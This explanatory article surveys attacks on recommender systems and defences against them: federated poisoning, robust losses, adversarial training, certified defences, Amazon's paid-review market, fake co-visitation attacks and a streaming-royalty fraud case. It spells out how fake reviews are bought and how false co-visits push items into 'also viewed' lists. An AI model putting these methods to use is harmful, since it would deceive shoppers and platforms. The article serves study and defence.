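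Keeping ratings private does not remove the problem either. In a federated recommender, each person's device trains on its own data and sends the operator only adjustments to the shared model. In *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who could see the shared model and controlled 0.1% of the devices was able to promote items strongly to one group, such as older people, with little effect on anyone else. The attacker doesn't have to invent believable ratings, because the devices can send any adjustment, and the operator lacks the ratings that would help to check it.

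## Models built to tolerate false ratings

An operator who can't tell which ratings are false can still train a model that reduces their effect. An average is the simplest case. Suppose four honest people give a film two stars and three false accounts give it five. The mean is 3.29 stars, but the median, the middle rating when they are put in order, is still 2. The median would also be 2 if the false accounts gave three stars, so the attacker gains nothing by giving more extreme ratings.

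This protection ends abruptly. A fourth false rating raises the median to 3.5 and a fifth raises it to 5, whereas the mean with five false ratings is only 3.67. Robust statistics work only if most of the people who rated the film under attack are honest. A service with millions of honest members may still lack an honest majority for a film that only four of them have rated. The median is also less precise than the mean when everyone is honest. If ratings follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more of them to match the mean's precision.

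### Limiting the effect of large errors

The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the ratings. Matrix factorisation also minimises squared error, so it shares the mean's weakness. An M-estimator replaces the square with a function that grows more slowly when the error is large. One classic choice is Huber's loss:

$$\rho(e)=\begin{cases} e^2/2 & \text{if } |e|\le k\\ k|e|-k^2/2 & \text{if } |e|>k\end{cases}$$

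Here *e* is the gap between a rating and the model's prediction, and the designer chooses the threshold *k*. In gradient descent, this means capping the error at *k* before using it to update the factors. With *k* = 1, if the model predicts two stars for a film, a false five-star rating changes the factors no more than a three-star rating would.

The same loss gives these estimates for the film with four honest two-star ratings:

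| False five-star ratings | Mean | Huber estimate, *k* = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.29 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 4.20 | 5 |

With five false ratings, both robust estimates are worse than the mean, because they now treat the honest ratings as the outliers.

In *Robust Collaborative Filtering*, Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007) built a matrix-factorisation method with M-estimators and studied its stability. They concluded that M-estimators "do not add significant stability to recommendation", although their algorithm could make better recommendations than existing ones.

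One likely reason is that a false account gets its own factors, which training adjusts to fit the account's ratings. Once the model fits them well, the errors are too small for the cap to matter. Most ratings in an average profile are also close to the films' real averages, so they never produce large errors, while the ratings of an honest person with unusual opinions often do.

This kind of defence is better suited to accidental clicks. The survey by Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on MIND, a data set of news reading, after adding random clicks equal to 10% of the data. It scored them by NDCG, which is higher when the articles a person chose appear near the top of the list. A loss that leaves out the clicks with the largest errors raised matrix factorisation's score by 7% on clean data and 14% on noisy data. Random clicks have no pattern for the model to fit, so their errors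 probably stay large enough to identify them. Another loss, which only reduces the effect of large errors, lowered the score by 12% on clean data and 7% on noisy data.

### Completing a matrix with corrupted users

Robust losses treat each rating separately, but an attacker usually controls every rating in a profile. In *Matrix Completion with Column Manipulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011) ask when an algorithm can recover the honest users' tastes if some users' ratings are entirely false. They write the full table of ratings as *L* + *C*, where *L* holds the honest tastes and has low rank, and *C* is zero except for the false users.

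Their algorithm first looks for accounts with unusually many ratings and discards some of those ratings at random, so that no account can dominate by rating everything. It then solves

$$\min_{L,\,C}\; \lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda\sum_u \lVert C_u\rVert_2$$

while requiring *L* + *C* to match every remaining rating. The first term, called the nuclear norm, tends to be small when few factors can explain *L*. The second adds up the size of each user's corrections, and it favours solutions that put large corrections on a few users over small corrections on everyone. The algorithm flags as manipulators the users who still need corrections.

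Chen, Xu and colleagues proved that this recovers the honest tastes exactly, with high probability, under several conditions. A small number of factors *r* must explain honest ratings perfectly. The evidence for each factor must also be spread over many people and items. Each honest rating must be present at random, with probability at least *p*. If there are *n* honest users and about as many items, and γ is the ratio of false users to honest ones, the remaining conditions are roughly

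$$p \ge c_1\,\frac{r\log^2 n}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma \le c_2\,\frac{p}{r\sqrt r\,\log^3 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. So the service can tolerate more false users if honest people rate more items, and fewer if tastes are more complicated. The false users can give any ratings to any items, though the proof assumes that which honest ratings are present doesn't depend on the false ones.

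A second theorem limits how much any algorithm could tolerate. If information is spread as evenly as possible and γ is at least 2*p*/*r*, an attacker can make any algorithm fail with a probability of at least 1/16. On a service with 10,000 users and 10,000 films, where each film has 100 ratings and ten factors explain taste, 20 accounts would be enough.

The reason is clearest in a model with one factor. If false accounts rate every film except the target as honest users would, and outnumber the honest users who rated the target, then, as in the honest majority problem, no algorithm can determine which group is lying, however long it runs. With ten factors, the attacker needs fewer accounts, presumably because the false accounts can imitate a taste that only some of the film's honest raters share.

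The positive guarantee is much weaker than this limit. In the same example, $c_2$ would have to be about 600 for the theorem to cover even one false account, and the theorem doesn't give the value of $c_2$. The algorithm did far better in simulations, where it could recover the honest tastes even when false users greatly outnumbered honest ones. But those false users rated at random and independently of each other, which a coordinated attacker has no reason to do.

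The conditions also exclude much of what happens on a real service, where ratings are not missing at random and honest people change theirs too often for any small set of factors to fit perfectly. People with rare tastes are a harder problem, because no method of this kind can distinguish a manipulator from an honest person whose taste is not a combination of other people's. The theorem only guarantees that such people do not spoil the results for everyone else.

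### Training against the worst small change

Another approach, adversarial training, involves repeatedly finding the small change that would do the most harm to a model while it is being fitted, and training the model to withstand that change. In image recognition, designers usually change the pixels slightly. A recommender's inputs are mostly the identities of users and items, which can't be changed slightly because changing user 17 into user 18 substitutes a different person. In 2018, He and colleagues therefore proposed adversarial personalised ranking (APR), which changes the learned factors instead.

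APR builds on a standard ranking method called Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR). For each user, BPR takes an item *i* that the user chose and an item *j* that the user did not, and adjusts the factors to put *i* ahead. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L(\Theta) = -\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,j})}}$$

where Θ stands for all the factors. APR then solves

$$\min_\Theta\Big[\mathcal L(\Theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(\Theta+\Delta)\Big]$$

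*Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) describes this as a game between two players. One chooses the shift Δ, of size at most ε, that damages the rankings most, and the other chooses factors that keep the damage small.

For example, suppose a user's factors are (1, 0), and the chosen item's factors minus the other item's are (0.5, 0) in one model and (0.5, 2) in another. The chosen item leads by 0.5 in both models. If the user's factors shift by 0.3 in the worst direction, the lead falls to 0.35 in the first model and to −0.12 in the second, which reverses the order. The plain ranking loss is the same for both models, but APR's loss is lower for the first.

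Such training can make rankings less fragile. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that He and colleagues found adversarial noise damaged a BPR model more than random noise did. But a false account changes the data from which the model learns, rather than adding a small shift to a finished model, and the resulting shift can be large. In the earlier one-factor example, three false ratings moved a film's factor from −0.8 to +0.25, a shift of 1.05, which is more than three times the 0.3 allowed here.

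APR also cannot distinguish false accounts from honest ones. If a false account has clicked on the target, both parts of the loss decrease when the model ranks the target higher for that account. Any protection for real users has to come from making the whole model less sensitive, so that protection needs to be tested against actual attacks.

Adversarial poisoning training (APT), a method from 2021, works with users instead of factors. The operator invents users whose ratings minimize the model's total error, then trains the model on them along with all the other users. The operator hopes the invented users will outweigh the attacker's fake ones.

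Two methods from 2024 vary the protection for each user instead of giving everyone the same amount. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced vulnerability-aware training, which sets the size of the shift according to how vulnerable each user is. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) introduced PamaCF, which scales the shift to the length of the user's factors, because a shift of 0.3 can overwhelm a user whose factors have a length of 0.5 but barely affects one whose factors have a length of 5.

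### Certificates from random samples

None of these training methods rules out a better attack, but a certificate provides a limited guarantee. It is a proof that no attack of a given size can change the output by more than a stated amount. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves such a guarantee for top-N lists, and it works with any recommendation algorithm.

PORE draws a random sample of users, trains a recommender on their ratings alone, and repeats this many times. In the main experiments, each recommender votes for one item per user in its sample. Each user then sees the ten items that received the most votes for that user. False accounts can affect only the recommenders whose samples contain them.

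Suppose Ana is one of 943 users and each sample contains 200 of them. If an attacker adds one account, it appears in about 21% of the samples that include Ana. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the votes from those samples, while the votes from the other 79% don't change. A film that had 20% of Ana's votes therefore keeps at least 15.8%. It is certain to stay in her top ten, because pushing it out would take ten other films with more than 15.8% each, which adds up to more than 100% of the votes.

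The guarantee weakens quickly as false accounts are added. With ten, only about 9% of Ana's samples are free of them. A film that every recommender had chosen would still be guaranteed, but only narrowly, because the attacker would have to split the other 91% among ten rivals. With 11, the proof no longer guarantees any film. For a larger MovieLens data set with 6,040 users and samples of 500, the same formula gives a limit of 27 false accounts. These limits are for the most favourable cases. Most people's guarantees fail with fewer false accounts because their votes are spread over many films.

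Smaller samples are less likely to contain a false account. When each sample contains 50 of the 943 users, the limit rises to about 45 accounts, but each recommender learns from much less data. Jia and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy when there is no attack.

The accuracy cost was small in their tests. The table gives the share of the ten recommended films that users had actually rated in data held back from training, first for one ordinary recommender and then for PORE. These tests used samples of 300 and 1,000 users, so the limits on false accounts are lower than those above:

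| Data | Base method | Ordinary | PORE | Guarantee ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 943 users | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% | 6 accounts |
| 943 users | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% | 6 accounts |
| 6,040 users | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% | 13 accounts |
| 6,040 users | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% | 13 accounts |

The gain in the last row is not too surprising, since combining many recommenders, as the winning teams in the Netflix contest did, can improve accuracy even without an attack.

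PORE's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. There are far too many possible samples to train on all of them, so Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders and used the vote counts to estimate safe bounds. The chance that any user's certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%. With 200 users per sample, training them all requires processing about 21,000 times as many user records as one ordinary training run, although the recommenders can train in parallel. Good recommendations require far fewer recommenders, and the rest only tighten the bounds. For a data set with ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues used 1,000.

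The guarantee is stronger than it needs to be, because it allows each false account to rate the entire catalogue, which would be easy to notice. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting how many items an account can rate would improve the proof. The guarantee also assumes that the initial table of ratings is clean, so it covers only false accounts that arrive later.

The proof also gives little assurance against push attacks. Even if nine of Ana's ten films are certain to stay, the attacker's film can take the tenth place. In the example with one false account, the attacker controls 21% of her votes and can give them all to one film, while the tenth film on her list had at most 10%. A single account would rarely have so much influence on an actual recommender, but the proof can't rule this out. Jia and colleagues leave push attacks to future work.

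Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier certificate for factorisation machines, which predict from features of the user and item. It bounds how far a prediction can move if someone changes a limited number of those features. This helps against an altered item description or history, but not against false users who change the model itself.

### Testing the defences together

The approaches differ in what they promise and what they cost:

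| Approach | Guarantee | Accuracy without an attack | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | None | From 12% lower to 7% higher in Zhang and colleagues' tests | Little more than ordinary training |
| Completion with corrupted users | Exact recovery under strict conditions | Perfect in theory, if those conditions hold | Suits moderately large matrices |
| Adversarial training | None | Slightly higher for APR and PamaCF, lower for APT | About 30% more time per training pass for APR and PamaCF |
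| PORE | Part of each list, against a few false accounts | Nearly unchanged or higher | Thousands of recommenders |

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because researchers rarely use the same data. Zhang and colleagues found more than 50 data sets in work on robustness, and nearly half appeared in only one paper. Some researchers also test on their own samples of larger data sets, which makes their results hard to repeat. Cheng and colleagues built ShillingREC, an open library of common attacks and recommenders that lets researchers run every combination under the same conditions. RecAD is a similar toolkit that also includes defences.

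Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison themselves, using a bandwagon attack on the MIND news data. The results for matrix factorisation were as follows. The target's score is NDCG for the promoted items, so a lower number means a better defence. The last column gives the share of users whose top item after the attack had already been in their top 50:

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Target's score | Stable lists |
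|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.055 | 71% |
| Reducing suspects' weight (GraphRfi) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.050 | 61% |
| Detection with a language model (LLM4Dec) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.025 | 65% |
| APT | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.046 | 67% |
| APR | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.026 | 90% |
| PamaCF | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.006 | 96% |

PamaCF reduced the target's score by 89% and slightly improved accuracy. This is unusual, because making a model more robust tends to make it less accurate on clean data. PamaCF's designers give a theoretical argument for the result, but several of them also co-wrote the survey, so an independent test would be useful.

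The models in this comparison were also poor recommenders. Zhang and colleagues stopped training early because, after longer training, the target's score was so low under every defence that they couldn't compare the defences. In their test with random clicks, matrix factorisation scored 4.57 on clean data, more than six times the 0.69 here. So the test shows which defence helps a partly trained model most. A fully trained model may have been much less vulnerable to this attack.

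The ranking also changed with the type of recommender. On SASRec, a sequential recommender, APR lowered accuracy from 6.50 to 6.14 and slightly raised the target's score, from 0.083 to 0.088. Zhang and colleagues suggest that APR, by shifting the factors, disrupts how a sequential model processes a person's history. LoRec, the detector based on a language model, cut the target's score to 0.003 with no loss of accuracy.

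Defences look less promising against stronger attacks. In 2026, Xie and colleagues tested PamaCF, APT and a PCA detector on MovieLens, using two optimised attacks and an improved version of each. PamaCF was the best defence in all eight combinations of attack and recommender, but it reduced the attacks' success in top-10 lists by only 11% to 39%. These percentages may understate its effect if some targets would have reached the lists without an attack. In one test on a BPR model, the improved version of an attack scored higher against PamaCF (0.0234) than the original did with no defence (0.0153).

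## Paid reviews on Amazon

Some Amazon sellers pay real customers for five-star reviews, rather than inventing accounts as the attackers in these experiments did. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. They could watch the sellers ask for fake reviews, whereas earlier researchers mostly had to infer which reviews were fake, for example from the ones Yelp filtered out. He (2023) gives a detailed account in the doctoral thesis *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation*, which includes a version of the paper.

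### How a seller buys a review

A seller posts a picture of the product in a Facebook group with a phrase such as "need reviews", and interested members reply by private message. The seller gives them search keywords, such as "cordless vacuum", instead of a link, which Amazon's software might detect. The reviewer searches Amazon for the keywords, recognises the product from its picture or title, and buys it. Once a five-star review appears, the seller refunds the price through PayPal and usually covers the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid reviewers cash, averaging $6.24 and never exceeding $15.

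Sellers want reviews that look natural, so they accept only people in the United States who have reviewed products before, and they encourage long reviews with photos and videos. An earlier draft of the paper, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), adds that sellers typically ask reviewers to wait ten days after the purchase, though those who want their money quickly do not always wait.

Some companies openly give away products in return for reviews, and Amazon has run such schemes itself. Those reviewers can give any rating and normally disclose the gift. In the Facebook groups, reviewers get the refund only if they give five stars, and many never use the product or even open the box.

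Between March and October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 of these groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, although many people belonged to more than one group. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but they soon reappeared. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) reports that 75% of the paid reviewers interviewed first heard about the trade through targeted advertisements on Facebook. Agents who recruit for sellers could use Facebook's data on people's searches and purchases to find likely reviewers.

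### Real people with real purchases

Paid reviewers may use their accounts mostly for ordinary shopping, and Amazon marks their reviews "Verified Purchase" because they did buy the product. The label is almost useless for identifying paid reviews. Among reviews of the products in the study, it appeared on 98% of those Amazon later deleted and 96% of those it kept.

Detectors that look for mass-produced profiles would also work poorly here, because two paid reviewers may have nothing in common except a few products they were both paid to praise. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) uses this overlap to look for the products of sellers who buy reviews, instead of the false accounts. It links products in a network when the same people have reviewed them.

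A varied rating history also gives a paid rating more influence on a recommender. The user-based method uses each rating's deviation from the rater's mean, so an account that gives everything five stars has no defined correlation with anyone and has to be ignored. If an account's mean is 4.2, its five-star rating counts as +0.8. A five-star rating from either account raises the average on the product page by the same amount.

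### What one review costs

When the reviewer buys the product, Amazon passes most of the price on to the seller, who then refunds all of it. The seller therefore loses the production cost *C*, plus the share of the price *P* that goes on sales tax (τ), PayPal's fee (*f*) and Amazon's commission (*c*). An ordinary sale earns the seller *P* − *C* − *cP*. If there is no extra cash payment, the number of additional ordinary sales that would pay for one review is

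$$n = \frac{C + P(\tau+f+c)}{P - C - cP}$$

He and colleagues use an average sales tax of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and, for many categories, an Amazon commission of 8%. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a paid review costs the seller $19.37 and an ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of the review. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. Buying reviews therefore suits products that are cheap to make relative to their price. One extra sale covers the cost of a review when production costs are less than about 37% of the price.

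At $19.37, a paid review costs about 160 times as much as the 12-cent phone verification for a fake Amazon account, but the seller also gets a purchase and an account with a history. Buying reviews can still be a cheap way to change a rating. If Amazon displayed a plain average, a product with 45 reviews and an average of 4.4 stars would need nine paid five-star reviews to reach 4.5, costing about $175. A product with 1,000 reviews and the same average would need 200, costing almost $3,900.

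Nuke attacks are much less attractive. To put a verified one-star review on a rival's $25 product, the attacker has to pay the rival the full price, and customers who are put off may buy from another seller instead of the attacker. This probably explains why the researchers saw sellers in the groups buying only positive reviews.

### Which products had paid reviews

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants scrolled through the groups and picked posts without regard to the type of product. They found each product on Amazon and recorded the seller's first and last requests for reviews. The researchers collected the product's new reviews and search position every day and its sales rank twice a week. Twice a month they also downloaded all of its reviews to see which ones Amazon had deleted.

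They compared these products with others that appeared in the same search results:

| | Products with paid reviews | Products in the same searches |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.4 stars | 4.2 stars |
| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Median time on Amazon | 156 days | 466 days |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |

New products were a small part of this market. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon, and about 8% had no reviews. Few products had low ratings either. The average was 4.4 stars, although earlier paid reviews may have raised it. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. The researchers found trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China.

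### Ratings and sales during a campaign

Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. After a campaign began, the average rating of a product's new reviews rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, and remained above their original level more than four weeks later.

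Purchases by the paid reviewers themselves may account for much of the increase in sales. Most of the products had averaged five to six new reviews a week, so nearly doubling that number added about five reviews, compared with only four more sales. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of products. Sellers also cut prices slightly and bought more advertising during campaigns, which would have increased sales even without the reviews.

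To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used an event in mid-March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers gained almost no reviews, while sellers who recruited at other times kept theirs for a while. The researchers treated the first group's products as a control group and matched them with the other sellers' products by age, rating and number of reviews. That left 987 products in the main group and 48 in the control group. Changes in price and advertising did not differ detectably between the groups.

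Amazon's sales rank gives the best-selling product in a category the number 1, so a lower number is better. After recruiting began, the control products' rank number rose by 22%, which fits the finding that sellers tend to start buying reviews when sales are falling. The other products' rank number was 31% lower relative to that change, so overall it fell by about 16% (1.22 × 0.69 ≈ 0.84). These percentages measure changes in rank, so they do not mean that sales rose by 31%.

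This comparison is better evidence than the rise from 16 sales to 20. If paid reviewers bought products in both groups, their purchases roughly cancel out. The main weakness is the small control group. The deletions also coincided with the start of the pandemic in the United States, when demand rose for some goods and collapsed for others. The analysis accounts for weekly changes that affected all products equally, but not for these differences between products. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false deletion dates four weeks earlier and four weeks later, they found no effect, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation.

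### Two routes from a review to a sale

A paid review can increase sales by raising the average rating that shoppers see, or by changing the data Amazon uses to decide which products to show them. *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work* (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021) says that Amazon's search algorithm takes ratings into account. Telling paid reviewers to find the product by searching for keywords may also help, because Amazon then records that someone searched for "cordless vacuum" and chose that product.

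The estimate from the March deletions combines the effects of both routes. Products moved up the search results during campaigns, with their position number falling by about a third after allowing for other factors. They largely kept those positions for two months after recruiting ended, even as sales fell. He and colleagues infer that sales fell because of worse ratings rather than lower visibility, so what shoppers read must matter to some extent. But the study did not track personalised recommendations, so it can't show whether paid reviews change what a collaborative filter suggests to someone who never searches for the product.

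Apple's App Store provides a clearer sign of the second route. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) found in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* that fake negative reviews pushed the apps they targeted up the charts. That would be very odd if reviews worked only by persuading readers. The ranking may reward activity of any kind.

### Do fake reviews pay?

Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless. A seller with a good product gains more from an early sale than a seller with a bad one, because satisfied customers come back and leave genuine good reviews. If mostly sellers of good products bought fake reviews, the reviews would work like advertising and help new products past the cold start.

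The Amazon data do not fit this theory well. After recruiting stopped, sales fell and the share of new reviews with one star rose by about 70%. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days did worst, and two months later more than 20% of their new ratings were one star.

Part of the 70% increase may occur simply because paid reviews stop diluting the honest ones. Suppose 12% of honest reviewers give a product one star. If half of the reviews during a campaign are paid, the one-star share is only 6%, and it doubles when the payments stop even though honest opinion hasn't changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because average ratings ended up lower than four weeks before the last request, when most of the campaigns had probably not started.

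The researchers also trained a program to tell whether one-star reviews were written before or after the campaigns. The version they describe in most detail was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The later reviews more often used words such as "broke", "return" and "waste money". This fits the idea that customers felt cheated, but the difference in wording is modest.

So customers probably lose, but the seller may still profit. A seller who buys five reviews for the $25 product that costs $15 to make needs about 12 extra sales to cover their cost. At four extra sales a week, that takes three weeks, which is within the period when sales stayed higher. The seller could still lose money if paid reviewers made many of those purchases. A seller with a larger margin would do better, and one without a known brand has little reputation to protect.

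Others think the damage to trust outweighs the gain. According to Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026), a George Mason University study suggests that businesses that use fake praise can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,350 people who use reviews, 83% said they would avoid a business if they learned it had fake or paid reviews. That figure comes from *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows* (2026), a press release from the marketing firm BestLyfe Group. Yelp commissioned the survey and has an interest in showing that people value trustworthy reviews.

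People often don't find out that reviews are fake, so they can't respond as they say they would. University of South Florida (2025) describes five experiments in which people judged whether reviews were real or fake. The researchers attribute the results to "truth bias", the tendency to believe information unless there is strong evidence against it. The one-star reviews are a more reliable penalty, because a customer whose humidifier breaks can leave one without knowing why its rating was so high, but they arrive after the seller has made the extra sales.

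### What platforms remove

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers had recruited reviewers in Facebook groups, compared with 23% for products that the researchers had not seen in those groups. The deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photos than those that remained. Sherry He and colleagues therefore think Amazon can identify many paid reviews, though nobody knows exactly which deleted reviews were fake.

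The typical campaign lasted less than a week, but half of the reviews Amazon deleted had already been online for at least 53 days, and the average was more than 100 days. The researchers did not see Amazon ban sellers for buying reviews or lower their products in search results. They suggest that buying reviews could become very unprofitable if Amazon lowered a product in search results when it deleted the product's fake reviews.

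Yelp and TripAdvisor also reported in 2025 that they remove up to 9% of submitted reviews in a typical year as fraudulent or not credible. Both depend on public trust in their reviews, so they benefit from appearing vigilant. A removal figure also doesn't show how many fakes a platform missed, and it can rise because detection has improved or because fraud has increased. By industry estimates, around 30% of online reviews are fake, though people disagree about what counts as fake.

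In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) asks whether platforms have a financial reason to let the trade in paid reviews continue. Amazon earns a commission on every sale, including those that fake reviews produce. The group campaigns against the power of large companies, so it has its own reason to emphasise this explanation. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices and whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but it had made no finding against Amazon by October 2026. He et al. could not tell whether Amazon was simply doing too little or was weighing short-term profit against its reputation.

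Osborne wants regulators to make platforms impose harsher penalties, including bans, consumer warnings and lower search positions. She also wants social networks to block more of the search terms that lead people to the groups and to check advertisers more carefully. Unlike deleting reviews months later, either measure would make recruiting reviewers riskier or more difficult.

### Rules in the United States and Britain

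Regulators can act against a five-star review by proving that a seller paid for it, without having to prove that the opinion is insincere. In February 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission used general consumer law to bring a case against a weight-loss supplement company for buying fake reviews on Amazon. The commission's specific rule on reviews, which took effect in October 2024, bans businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, and from offering payment on condition that a review is positive or negative. The commission can seek civil penalties from those who knowingly break the rule. A platform is not liable merely for hosting fake reviews that customers have posted.

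Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans people from writing or commissioning fake reviews, and it requires companies that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can rule that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. In June 2025, as a result of an investigation the authority had opened in 2020, Amazon promised to improve its detection of fake reviews and to punish the sellers and reviewers responsible.

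*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), by the authority's executive director for consumer protection, covers the first 18 months of the new powers. The authority had opened 20 investigations of all kinds. Since April 2026 it had settled seven and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. Its five investigations of misleading reviews, into Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists, were still open in October 2026. Cochrane also warned that a business can break the law even if it doesn't pay customers for reviews, for example by asking its own staff to review its products.

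## Fake plays and clicks in systems that learn from behaviour

Amazon sellers paid recruits to give five-star ratings, but the recruits really did buy the products. This suggests that a simple defence would be to ignore ratings and learn only from what people do.

### The case for behaviour

The best argument for learning from behaviour is that actions are easier to verify than opinions. Nobody can prove that Dan secretly likes *Alien*, but a music service can investigate whether a person was listening when an account played a song. It can check which device made the request, who pays for the account and how many hours a day the music runs.

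Behaviour is also plentiful. A film with 20 ratings might have 2,000 plays, so a handful of false plays would make little difference. Some behaviour also takes money or time to fake, such as buying a blender or watching a two-hour film. Wang and colleagues list cost as one of the main constraints on an attacker, along with limited knowledge and the need to stay hidden, so signals that take more money or time to fake should attract fewer fakes. A nuke attack also becomes harder, because an outsider can give a film one star but can't remove the plays it already has.

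How vulnerable a system is to fake behaviour depends largely on which behaviour it records. A click is free, and it is much weaker evidence of a person's taste than a purchase.

### False visits to linked items

Many sites show a list headed "people who viewed this also viewed". Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the kind of system that produces such lists. It stores a graph in which each item is a point, labelled with its number of views. A line between two items carries the number of times people visited both, called co-visits. The system ranks the other items by their similarity to the one on the screen, which on YouTube depended on

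$$s_{i,j}=\frac{w_{i,j}}{w_i\,w_j}$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the number of co-visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two items' views. Dividing by the views stops the most popular items from appearing on every list.

Dividing co-visits by the product of two videos' view counts also makes obscure items easy to push. Suppose a cooking video has 1,000 views, a hit video has 10,000, and the two have 200 co-visits. Their similarity is 200/(1,000 × 10,000), or 0.00002. A new video has 100 views and no co-visits with the cooking video. If a script opens both three times, their similarity becomes 3/(1,003 × 103), or about 0.00003, which ranks the new video above the hit in similarity to the cooking video.

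These systems therefore leave out items below a popularity threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 views, the attacker has to add 900 false views to the new video, including at least 21 co-visits with the cooking video. That is 300 times as much work as before, but a script can do it.

An attacker with a limited number of false visits has to decide how to distribute them. Yang and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses the items whose lists the target should join and works out how many false co-visits each one needs. They measured success by the probability that a random visitor to the site would see the target. An attacker can also demote an item by pushing others above it on each list, so nuke attacks remain possible even though nobody can record a dislike.

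Only an insider would know the whole graph of co-visits. An outsider could see view counts and recommendation lists on YouTube, but only the lists on Amazon or eBay. Yang and colleagues estimated the missing information by experiment. The attacker adds a fake item and gives it co-visits until it appears on a list. If that takes six co-visits, the attacker infers that the items ranked above it have at least six each.

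Yang and colleagues tried the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Over about 21 days they repeatedly inserted false co-visits by viewing chosen items in the same browser session, and checked the results after two to three days. They reported that the attacks were feasible and effective on these services and on synthetic data. The tests on live services are much stronger evidence than tests that add rows to a copy of MovieLens, because the companies' own defences were running. But the companies have had nine years to change their systems, so the result doesn't show that the same attack would work now.

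Removing the ratings defeated the older attacks, because false profiles only work against a user–item matrix of ratings. But it also led attackers to forge visits, which are easier to fake than ratings. The defences that Yang and colleagues proposed mostly try to make faking visits harder, by asking visitors to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop programs) or by counting only the visits of registered users. They also suggested rounding the public view counts, so that 3,827 views might appear as "3500+". That probably helps less, because their own method of probing the lists was designed for attackers who can't see any view counts.

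### Real people who did not choose the video

Checking that a person was present doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues cite a 2013 attack that used cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site. The other site then records visits that a real customer never meant to make.

Kuchhal and Li (2022) studied a campaign that got YouTube views from real people. The free streaming service 123Movies made its users watch a YouTube video before their film would start. Because real people were watching and the video played on their screens, each view would pass a test for bots. But they watched it to get to their film, so the views are not evidence that they were interested in the video.

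### A thousand accounts playing music all day

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts to play songs he owned, and collected the royalties. In the indictment *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors alleged that he obtained more than $10 million between 2017 and 2024 from services such as Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music.

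Many of the figures come from Smith's emails. In October 2017 he calculated that he had 1,040 accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, those 661,440 daily plays would earn $1.2 million a year. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. By 2023 the accounts were generating 80.9 million plays in one month, or about 2.7 million a day, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

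A service would notice if one unknown song had a billion plays, so Smith spread the plays across many songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. The hard part was finding enough songs. His own catalogue was too small, and from 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied him with hundreds of thousands of generated tracks. Smith gave the tracks random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and attributed them to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball". He registered the accounts under false names, paid for them with debit cards in those names and hid that they all ran from his home.

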